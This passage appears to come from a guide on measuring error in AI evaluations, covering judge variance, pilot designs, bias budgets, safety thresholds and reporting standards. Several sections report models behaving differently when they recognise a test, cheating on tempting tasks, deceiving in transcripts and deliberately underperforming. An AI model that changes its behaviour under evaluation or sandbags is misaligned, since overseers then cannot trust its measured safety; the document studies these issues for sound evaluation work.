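The pilot needs more than one score for each pairing of a model or judge with an item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains that a single score per model and item can't show whether an unexpected failure reflects a lasting weakness on that item or bad luck. Similarly, a single score per judge and item can't separate luck from a judge's lasting tendency to score that item too high or too low. The distinction affects the design of the main test, because rerunning an item averages out luck but not the judge's tendency.

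### Predicting the error of other designs

Suppose the pilot gives these components:

| Source | Variance component | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.10 | 32 points |
| Prompt | 0.0004 | 2 points |
| Judge | 0.0016 | 4 points |
| Item×judge | 0.02 | 14 points |
| Residual | 0.05 | 22 points |

To predict the error of a new test, divide each component by the number of separate draws that the test averages over:

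$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×judge}}}{NJ} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NVJR}$$

The test has $N$ items, $V$ prompts, $J$ judges and $R$ runs per combination. With 500 items, one prompt, one judge and one run per combination, the five variance terms are 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0016, 0.00004 and 0.0001. They add up to 0.00234, so the standard error is 4.8 points.

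The usual formula takes the variance of the 500 scores, 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.17, and gives a standard error of √(0.17/500), or only 1.8 points. It leaves out the variance from the prompt and the judge's general leniency because each shifts all 500 scores by the same amount. Together they contribute 0.0020 of the mean score's total variance of 0.00234.

| Design | Scored outputs | Standard error |
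|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one prompt, one judge | 500 | 4.8 points |
| The same, with four runs per item | 2,000 | 4.8 points |
| 2,000 items, one prompt, one judge | 2,000 | 4.6 points |
| 500 items, each with two prompts and two judges | 2,000 | 3.5 points |
| 500 items, one prompt, four judges taking turns | 500 | 3.4 points |
| 500 items, four prompts and four judges taking turns | 500 | 2.9 points |

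Quadrupling the number of items hardly helps here. Even with unlimited items, one prompt and one judge would leave an error of 4.5 points. Using the same effort to add a second prompt and a second judge reduces the error to 3.5 points.

The last two designs require even fewer scores, with only one per item. With four judges, each grades a quarter of the items, so the overall score still averages over all four. This would make a poor pilot because no two judges grade the same item, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether an unusual score came from the judge or the item. A sensible plan is therefore to test every item under every condition in a small pilot, then divide the items among the conditions in the main test.

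### Fixed and random factors

The 1.8-point error is correct for a narrower claim. In a mixed model, a factor is random if the conclusion should extend to other members of the same group, such as other suitable judges. It is fixed if the conclusion concerns only the members in the test. The choice follows from the estimand. With 500 items, one prompt and one judge, the same data support four claims:

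| Claim | Random factors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These items, with this prompt and judge | None | 1.0 point |
| Similar items, with this prompt and judge | Items | 1.8 points |
| Similar items and prompts, with this judge | Items and prompts | 2.7 points |
| Similar items, prompts and judges | Items, prompts and judges | 4.8 points |

If the judge is fixed, its general leniency is part of the quantity the score estimates. Its deviations from that leniency on particular items still cause error when the claim extends to similar items, because the deviations would differ on another set of items.

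In Kishore's example with four prompts and three models as raters, treating the models as fixed raises the reliability from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure applies only to ratings from those three models and doesn't generalize to other capable models.

Some judge panels are hard to classify as fixed or random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats judges as fixed in its statistical model, because evaluators usually choose them deliberately, but its intervals still include the uncertainty from generalizing to new judges. When the target is the average of one fixed panel, these intervals are too wide and contain the true value 99–100% of the time.

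### Sharing the grading among several judges

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tested having judges take turns. Five models each answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, ten times. The same five models then graded every answer from 1 to 10. With one answer per question and one judge, differences in the judges' leniency accounted for more than 94% of the variance in each model's benchmark score.

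The researchers compared four ways of using five gradings per question and counted how often each one ranked a different model first than the full panel did.

| Who grades | New answers per question | Wrong model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge grades everything | 5 | 51% |
| A random judge grades each answer | 5 | 33% |
| All five judges grade one answer | 1 | 27% |
| The five judges take turns | 5 | 20% |

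When judges take turns, each counts equally in the score, so their differences from the panel's average cancel out. Choosing judges at random leaves some of those differences in the score. Having all five judges grade the same answer also removes them, but the score then depends more on how good that one answer happened to be.

The budget in this comparison counts gradings but not the cost of producing answers. Taking turns needs five answers per question, whereas the full panel needs one. For an agent that works for hours on each task, the full panel could be much cheaper for the same number of gradings. Taking turns doesn't have this disadvantage when the evaluator wants only one answer and one grading per question, because it then costs about the same as using a single judge, provided that the judges' prices are similar.

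Zhu and colleagues recommend shuffling the questions first, so that no judge gets most of the questions on one topic. They also treat their panel as fixed. In the earlier example with one prompt and four judges taking turns, the error would be 2.7 points for a claim about the average of those four judges and 3.4 points for a claim that extended to other judges.

On MindEval, which simulates mental-health support sessions, a single judge ranked the wrong model first 20% of the time. The other three methods always agreed with the panel on the best model, so the advantage of taking turns over the full panel depends on the test.

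### Comparing models

When the same judge scores two models, its general leniency cancels out in the difference between their scores, but any favouritism towards one model remains. In Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated Gemini 3 Flash higher than Qwen 2.5 7B by 2.7 points, while Qwen rated itself and Gemini equally.

For comparisons, the design therefore has to reduce interactions with the tested model. Stanford AIMS Lab summarises this with the generalizability coefficient, which is the share of variance in the averaged scores that comes from real differences between models:

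$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model×item}}}{N} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model×judge}}}{J} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NJ}}$$

Suppose the four components, in the order they appear in the denominator, are 0.0025, 0.05, 0.0004 and 0.05. With 100 items and one judge, $G$ is 0.64. Four times as many gradings would raise $G$ to 0.79 with 400 items and one judge, 0.78 with 100 items and four judges, and 0.81 with 200 items and two judges. With one judge, $G$ cannot exceed 0.86, however many items the evaluator adds.

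Gringras's estimate of 0.251 for a composite safety score was a coefficient of this type, with benchmarks and scaffolds in place of items and judges.

### Three applications of Total Evaluation Error

Messing applies these methods to language models and calls the approach Total Evaluation Error. The figures below come from the latest version of the paper and differ from those in an earlier version.

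**AILuminate.** Four models responded to 36 prompts from this safety benchmark. After dropping three refusals, Messing had three judges rate the remaining 141 responses as safe or unsafe. Differences in the judges' general leniency contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and item×judge differences contributed another 16.7%. Differences between items in the same hazard category contributed 20.8%, and the wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself. Most responses were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about whether borderline refusals were adequate.

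According to the projection formula, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

**MMLU** is a knowledge test graded with an answer key, so there were no judges. Differences between questions in the same category contributed 72.2% of the variance, while prompts and their interactions contributed 2.7%. In a logistic model, which suits pass/fail scores better, prompts contributed 6.1%, but questions were still by far the largest source.

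Messing used these results to plan tests with a fixed number of model calls. The recommended plan was to add questions first, then add prompts once all 200 available questions were in use. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan. Adding prompts eventually halved the error compared with a test that used one prompt. An evaluator with an unlimited supply of questions would have had less reason to add prompts.

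Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Messing had three judges grade 4,676 of these comparisons, each using five prompts. The usual 95% interval, based on one judge and one prompt, was reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, it contained the true value only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the average for that judge and prompt.

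The "true value" in this test was the average over all the judges and prompts, so the 78% figure doesn't measure how well judges match people. When the judges rated answers on a five-point scale, averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with the individual human voter from 67.0% to 72.5%. When they chose directly between the two answers, it rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

### The gain from submitting many variants

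Developers can exploit the variance that these methods measure. If a developer submits several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will probably be too high. The expected gain is the standard deviation of the score's error multiplied by the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions, the multiplier is about 2. Messing chose 27 because Singh and colleagues had found 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch.

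The site ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a lead of 56 points means winning about 58% of the time.

| Scoring method | Gain on the 4,676 comparisons | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one prompt | 56 Elo points | 41 Elo points |
| Human votes | 45 Elo points | 10 Elo points |
| Three judges, five prompts | 32 Elo points | 7 Elo points |

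The middle column reflects small samples, with a median of 163 comparisons per model. The last column uses the typical number of votes at a model's launch. With more votes, most of the gain under human voting disappears, but the gain under a single judge and prompt remains large because extra comparisons don't average out that judge's preferences.

These studies are a limited basis for general claims. The AILuminate result depends on 36 prompts and three judges, the MMLU result depends on 200 questions, and all the tasks were in English. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded Messing's salary for the work. AILuminate has since replaced its panel of judges with an evaluator that MLCommons trained, so the 43.8% figure doesn't describe the benchmark's current grading.

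### Why shares from different studies aren't comparable

A percentage share depends on the design of the study as well as on the size of the effect, so the shares for judges on MT-Bench (94%) and AILuminate (43.8%) do not by themselves show that judges matter twice as much on MT-Bench. The table applies three calculations to the components from the worked example, each with one prompt and one judge.

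| Source | Share for a single score | Share for the average of 50 items | Share for the average of 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 58% | 37% | 9% |
| Prompt | 0.2% | 7% | 17% |
| Judge | 0.9% | 30% | 68% |
| Item×judge | 12% | 7% | 2% |
| Residual | 29% | 19% | 4% |

The judges are the same in all three columns, but their share of the total variance rises from under 1% to 68% as averaging reduces the other sources.

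The same thing happens in real data. The variance components that Zhu and colleagues report for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench imply that judges account for 21% of the variance of a single score and 96% of the variance of the benchmark average. In an appendix to an earlier version of Messing's paper, differences between MMLU questions in the same category accounted for 43% of the total variance, and randomness in the models' answers accounted for 20%. In the latest version, those question differences account for 72.2%, probably because that version divides up the variance of the average, from which repeated runs have removed most of the randomness.

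Each source's share of the variance also depends on what the study varied. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, treating each model's score on each of six benchmarks as one observation. The choice of benchmark explained 43% of the variance, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. The contributor who submitted the model explained about 9%, the model's architecture 4%, and its type of tuning or deployment 2%. The rest was interactions and residual variance.

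The 43% for benchmarks and the 43.8% for judges on AILuminate are unrelated. Hardy and colleagues didn't vary judges or prompts, so their results can't show whether either matters. Not all the variance in their study is error, because contributors use different training data and methods, which can make their models better or worse. Hardy and colleagues count this variance as noise only when the question is about something else, such as which architecture works best.

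Khan and Hadfield-Menell's crossed study of safety scorers reported standard deviations in the unsafe rate instead of percentages. Standard deviations are easier to compare with other studies, as long as the scoring scale and the range of judges, prompts and items are similar.

### What the pilot can't measure

A pilot can only estimate the effects of conditions that it varies, so if every run uses the same scaffold and hosting company, it can't estimate the variance from either. The estimates also depend on how widely the conditions vary. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide sensitivity to prompts, while paraphrases that change the grading criteria exaggerate it. A fault in the pilot can also look like a real effect, as the cut-off MMLU responses described earlier would have done.

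Variance components estimated on one model may not apply to another. On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that the judge component was almost three times as large for Qwen's answers as for GPT-5.2's. A pilot that used only GPT-5.2 would have made a test of Qwen look much more precise than it was.

Even a well-designed pilot estimates the judge component poorly if it has few judges. In the worked example, the estimated standard deviation across the four judges was 4 points. If judges' leniency follows a bell curve, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 1 to 17 points. The predicted error for a test with one judge, 4.8 points, could then be from 3 to 18. Kishore's simulation had the same problem with three models as raters. The estimated variance in their leniency was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

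Kishore suggests using six to ten prompts, which are easy to write. Suitable judges are harder to find, so the evaluator may have to treat the panel as fixed and limit the claim to that panel's verdicts. The pilot can still help the evaluator choose between designs when one source of variance is clearly the largest. In Messing's standard simulations, the projections always identified the change that would reduce the error most.

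Biases that all the judges share don't appear in any variance component. Kishore made the simulated models favour long responses. The models' combined ratings had almost the same average as the human ratings and a correlation of 0.88 with them, so the usual checks didn't reveal the bias. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human ratings with the length of each response. The bias also made the ratings look more reliable, because the calculation treated consistent differences due to length as real differences in quality.

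The pilot doesn't reveal coverage error or contamination, because both affect the results under every prompt and judge. If the task pool leaves out coded hate speech, the pilot won't test it with any prompt or judge. If the tested model has memorised the answers, its score will be too high across all prompts and judges, and that consistency will make the inflated score look dependable.

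## Building and reporting a complete error budget

The evaluator estimates the variance components from a pilot study and the biases from separate checks, and then has to combine them, even though some entries are well measured and others are guesses. The two budgets below use invented inputs, which each table marks as assumed.

### A capability budget

Suppose a model passes 62% of 500 programming tasks. The estimand is its success rate on all of a company's programming work, averaged over reasonable prompts and scaffolds.

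| Source | Direction | Size in points (range) | Evidence | Cheapest next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tasks | Either | Standard error 2.2 | Assumed: 500 independent tasks | Recalculate with related tasks grouped |
| Prompts and scaffolds | Either | Standard deviation 3 | Assumed: a small pilot | Run 50 tasks with more prompts and a second scaffold |
| Grader | Score too low | −2.1 (−3 to −1) | Assumed: it accepts 95% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones | Have experts regrade 100 random responses |
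| Contamination | Score too high | +4 (0 to +8) | Assumed: 20% of tasks leaked, with an average gain of 20 points | Compare old and new tasks, using an older model as a control |
| Coverage | Score too high | +10 (+4 to +16) | Assumed: the pool lacks 40% of the target, and a small trial put the pass rate there at 37% (22–52%) | Run 200 tasks of the missing kinds |

The net bias is 10 + 4 − 2.1 = +11.9 points. Adding the random errors gives:

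$$\text{root mean square error} = \sqrt{11.9^2 + 2.2^2 + 3^2} \approx 12.5 \text{ points}$$

Most of the error in the 62% figure is in one direction, and the best single estimate of the true rate is about 50%. A typical report would give a standard error of 2.2 points, which is misleading. Reporting "62% ± 12.5" would also be misleading, because it implies that the error is symmetric.

The random errors alone total 3.7 points, so the reported standard error would be 41% too small even without any bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found larger gaps in its safety and political-ideology examples, where the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

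The budget also helps the evaluator decide which error to reduce next. Running 5,000 tasks instead of 500 would lower the total error only from 12.5 to 12.3 points, while removing the coverage bias would lower it to 4.2.

### Why adding the biases is an approximation

One error can change the size of another, so simply adding the biases together can give the wrong total. This grader records a real difference of 1 point as 0.92 points, because it accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. Grading errors and leaks also affect only the tasks in the pool, which represent 60% of the target.

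A more exact calculation removes the errors one at a time. If the evaluator measured the 4-point contamination effect in recorded scores, the score without leaks is 58%. Correcting for grader errors gives (58 − 3)/0.92, or 59.8%. If experts graded the trial of the missing tasks, the rate for the whole target is 0.6 × 59.8% + 0.4 × 37%, or 50.7%. The total bias is 11.3 points instead of 11.9. The difference hardly matters here, but it can be large when a score is near 0% or 100%.

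The uncertainty in the biases matters much more. Adding the low ends of the three ranges gives a net bias of +1 point, and adding the high ends gives +23. Random error adds 7.3 points on each side, so the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

That range assumes the worst combination of errors. If the biases are independent and every value in each range is equally likely, the 95% interval is 39–61%. The biases are probably not independent, though, because public tasks from popular projects may be both easier than the company's work and more likely to have leaked. An evaluator who uses the narrower interval should state the assumption and show the wider range beside it.

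The claim that the biases inflate the score still holds, since the net bias is positive throughout its range. But the wider range for the true rate extends past both 50% and 62%, so we can no longer say that the rate is above 50% or that it is below 62%.

### An alignment budget

In the alignment example, the deception judge described earlier flagged 29 of 1,000 transcripts. Correcting for the judge's mistakes gave an estimated deception rate of 1.0%, with a combined standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The remaining question is how this rate relates to deployment.

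For a rare behaviour, the remaining biases are easier to express as factors than as percentage points, because subtracting 2 points from a 1% rate would give a negative rate. A factor of 2 means that the deployment rate is twice the test rate.

| Source | Direction | Size | Evidence | Cheapest next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of transcripts | Either | 0.6 points | Assumed: 1,000 independent transcripts | Add transcripts |
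| Judge's false-positive rate | Either | 1.1 points | Assumed: four mistakes in 200 honest transcripts | Have people read the 29 flagged transcripts |
| Judge's sensitivity | Either | 0.05 points | Assumed: 50 deceptive examples | Label more realistic examples |
| Test recognition | Unknown | Factor of 0.5 to 5 | Assumed, with the studies below as a rough guide | Rerun the test with fewer signs that it is one |
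| Unrepresentative scenarios | Test rate probably too high | Factor of 0.1 to 2 | Assumed: the scenarios are unusually tempting but may omit some worse situations | Rerun them without the pressure, and compare them with logs |

The range for test recognition has to allow for error in both directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment with a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, a factor of about 5, but lowered Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the experiment compared two versions of a test, not a test with deployment.

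OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. A model that recognises a test but misjudges its purpose may therefore look less safe than it is.

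Multiplying the two ranges gives a combined factor of 0.05 to 10. Even if the 1.0% test rate were exact, the deployment rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 10%. The upper limit of the 95% interval for the test rate is about 3.5%, which raises the top of the range to about 35%.

| Conclusion | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived someone in at least one test run | Yes, once a person has confirmed one of the flagged transcripts |
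| It deceives people in fewer than 5% of runs of similar scenarios | Yes, because the upper limit is about 3.5% |
| It deceives users in about 1% of real conversations | No, because the range is 0% to 35% |
| It deceives users in fewer than 5% of real conversations | Only if the combined factor is below about 1.4 |

Reading the 29 flagged transcripts would lower the upper limit for the test rate to about 1.6% and the top of the deployment range to 16%. After that, reading more transcripts would help very little, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the two assumed factors.

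### Biases that nobody can estimate

Evaluators can handle a bias they can't measure in three ways, and can combine all three in one budget.

Bounds, such as the earlier range that allowed any pass rate from 0% to 100% on the missing tasks, require the fewest assumptions. They are often too wide to settle a decision, but they show how much a narrower range depends on judgement. Sometimes a weak assumption narrows them a lot. In the capability budget, assuming only that the model does no better on the missing tasks than on the others rules out a negative coverage bias.

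Structured expert judgement can narrow a range further. The evaluator asks experts about a quantity that somebody could measure in principle, such as the pass rate on a stated kind of task. Each expert privately gives a low, a high and a best estimate, with a reason. The experts then compare reasons and revise their estimates, and the evaluator publishes the individual answers as well as the average. It helps to include some questions whose answers only the evaluator knows. The statistician Roger Cooke's method uses these questions to give more weight to experts whose stated ranges prove accurate.

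An informal poll of staff is much weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and level of detail, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

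Experts can also help find errors that are missing from a budget. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways they could mislead a user, along with 196 possible mitigations. The paper's scoring system, BenchRisk, multiplies each problem's severity by its likelihood, both rated from 0 to 1. It assumes every problem will occur unless the benchmark's developers have done something about it.

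Unlimited access to a benchmark lets developers tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1, which multiply to a risk of 0.8. Restricting access lowers the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk to 0.24, so the benchmark earns 0.56 points. A final score of 100 means that the benchmark's developers have mitigated every known risk.

The safety benchmark AILuminate had the highest average across BenchRisk's five categories, at 74, though some of the BenchRisk researchers had helped create it. GPQA averaged 43 and GSM8K 31. Most benchmarks scored worst on longevity, usually because their developers had published the test items. The list also shows common gaps in coverage. For example, 16 of the 26 benchmarks had no mitigation for defining the task too broadly.

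A BenchRisk score can't supply the sizes in an error budget, because a score like GPQA's 43 doesn't mean that the benchmark's results are off by any particular number of points. The ratings are also partly subjective. When five of the researchers separately assessed one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. The list is most useful for checking whether the budget is missing any lines before estimating the size of each one.

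In a sensitivity analysis, the evaluator calculates how large a bias would have to be to change the conclusion, instead of estimating its actual size. In the alignment example, the claim that deception is rarer than 5% in deployment fails if the combined factor exceeds 1.4. After people have read the flagged transcripts, that threshold rises to 3.1. Readers can then judge whether a factor that large is plausible, even if they disagree about the best estimate.

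### The objection of false precision

Critics may object that including guessed biases makes a budget look more scientific than it is. A reader who sees "+11.9 points" may not realize that the largest input to the calculation came from a small trial and an assumption about the company's work.

The main reply is that leaving out a bias is also a guess, because it sets the bias to exactly zero. That is usually harder to defend than a wide range. In the capability example, omitting the coverage error assumes that the model does as well on the missing tasks as on the included ones, although the trial suggested a gap of 25 points.

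This reply justifies including a range but doesn't always justify adjusting the score. Subtracting a guessed bias brings the estimate closer to the truth only if the guess has the right sign and is less than twice the true bias. A 10-point coverage correction therefore helps if the true bias is above 5 points, as it is across most of the assumed range. For test recognition, even the direction of the bias is uncertain, so the evaluator should widen the range without adjusting the estimate.

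A developer could also choose wide ranges to make an unwelcome result look inconclusive, and a critic could do the same to a reassuring one. To make this harder, the evaluator can set the ranges before seeing the score and publish the unadjusted result next to the adjusted one.

### Comparing the budget with a safety threshold

A safety threshold is a level of capability or misbehaviour at which a developer has agreed to act, for example by adding safeguards. The evaluator should compare the score's whole uncertainty range with the threshold, because the true value may be above the threshold even when the score is below it.

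Suppose the 500 tasks measure a dangerous capability and the threshold is 70%. The usual 95% interval around 62% has an upper limit of about 66%, and the range from the full budget has an upper limit of 68%, so both are below the threshold. But if the threshold refers to the most a skilled user could achieve, the budget also needs a line for weak elicitation. If weak elicitation lowered the score by 0 to 15 points, the upper limit would rise to 83%, and the test could no longer rule out a dangerous level of capability.

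Errors that could hide danger deserve the most attention. In a test of a dangerous capability, these include weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance by the model, early timeouts and a grader that rejects working answers. Contamination usually makes the model look more dangerous, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm. A test of misbehaviour can miss danger if the judge overlooks violations, the scenarios omit the worst situations, or the model behaves better because it recognises the test.

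If the range includes the threshold, the evaluator should run the check most likely to move the relevant end of the range. If there is no time, the developer could act as if the model had crossed the threshold. This is sensible when missing a danger would be much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, but always doing this would restrict many harmless models, because the ranges are often wide. The choice depends on how harmful each mistake would be, which the error budget doesn't measure.

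### Comparing two models

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. Errors that affect both models' scores partly cancel in such a comparison, but remain in any claim about one model alone.

Suppose model A scores 62% on the programming tasks, with the biases in the capability budget, and an older model B scores 56%. The grader lowers both scores by 2.1 points. Coverage raises A's score by 10 points and B's by 9, and contamination raises A's by 4 and B's by nothing. The net biases are +11.9 and +6.9, so 5 points of A's 6-point lead are bias. Contamination accounts for 4 of those points because it affects only A. Coverage accounts for just 1, although it is the largest entry in each model's own budget, because most of the coverage error cancels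 when the scores are compared.

A comparison of two models therefore needs its own budget, which lists the difference between their biases for each source of error and uses the paired standard error.

### What recent reports include

Developers' safety reports contain some of these entries. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the standard later that year in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025).

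For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the requirement in full or in part, but no report met more than 11 of them for any single test. No report included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or specific results that would have refuted its conclusions. Developers also differed in what they reported. On a test of practical virology knowledge, Gemini's report gave confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while the other two gave expert scores but no intervals.

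The same virology test shows how the answer format can hide a growing capability. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. The test's developer, SecureBio, later used a harder format in which models had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, but SecureBio hadn't yet published the format it recommended.

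EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a collection of reported benchmark results, finds that 78% of those results omit at least one applicable setting. The most common omissions are the limit on output length and the decoding settings, which control how a model selects its words. Without the output limit, a reader can't tell whether cut-off responses might have lowered a score.

More recent system cards report on test recognition but may not estimate its effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (November 2026) argues that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. According to the post, a judge with access to evidence about the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus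 5.5. Under the simple model of test recognition described earlier, the correction factor would be 1/0.57, or about 1.8, if the model never misbehaved in those transcripts, and below 1 if it misbehaved more often in them than in the others.

System cards also describe overall risk in words. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Letting uncertainty change the rating is consistent with comparing a whole range with a threshold, but readers can't tell from the two labels how wide the range is.

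OpenAI (2026) keeps a change log in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. In September, it noted there that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. Without such a note, readers might mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

Some of the most important evidence isn't public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal evaluations, monitoring and other non-public evidence. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions and tried to indicate where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. Outside readers can't check error budget entries that depend on such evidence, but they can see that an independent reviewer examined some of them.

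### A one-page reporting form

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating required disclosures from more detailed, enhanced ones for surveys that use AI. The required disclosures cover the tasks given to AI, the number of human respondents, and the validation and human oversight. The enhanced disclosures are for studies that others need to reproduce or audit. The form below applies the same division to AI evaluations.

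| Entry | Always report | Add when the decision is important |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The estimand, the target population and the decision the score should inform | The result that would have changed the conclusion, and the date the evaluator wrote it down |
| System | Model version, scaffold, tools, prompts and active safeguards | Output limits, decoding settings and the effort spent on elicitation |
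| Result | Score, number of items, runs per item and missing runs | Results for each item, and all exclusions and reruns |
| Random error | Standard error and the sources it includes | Variance components from a pilot |
| Biases | Direction and range for specification, coverage, missing runs, contamination, elicitation, test recognition and grading, or "not assessed" | The evidence for each range and the cheapest next check |
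| Conclusion | The whole range, compared with any threshold | The size of bias that would reverse the conclusion |
| Independence | The evaluator's relationship with the developer | Disagreements, and the name of anyone who checked non-public evidence |
| Changes | The date and version of the test | Results on both the old and new versions |

The "not assessed" option is important because a blank could mean either that the evaluator found no bias or that nobody looked.

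*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, advises withholding dangerous test material and jailbreak methods from the public. Evaluators can still describe how they built and validated the test. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the omitted details to an independent third party and publishing a statement from that party.

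### A reviewer's checklist

1. Does the conclusion concern the same system, tasks and period as the estimand?
2. Does the standard error use the number of independent items, or does it count repeated runs as new items?
3. Which entry contributes most to the total error, and does its evidence come from this model and this test?
4. Does the conclusion survive a plausible range for every bias marked "not assessed"?
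5. Has the evaluator counted any error twice, such as a leak under both coverage and measurement?
6. Did people check the grader on a random sample of this model's responses?
7. Which errors could hide danger, and how far would they move the result towards the threshold?
8. If the report compares models, which biases differ between them?
9. Did the evaluator choose the exclusions, ranges and threshold before seeing the score?
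10. If the main evidence is private, who outside the developer has examined it?
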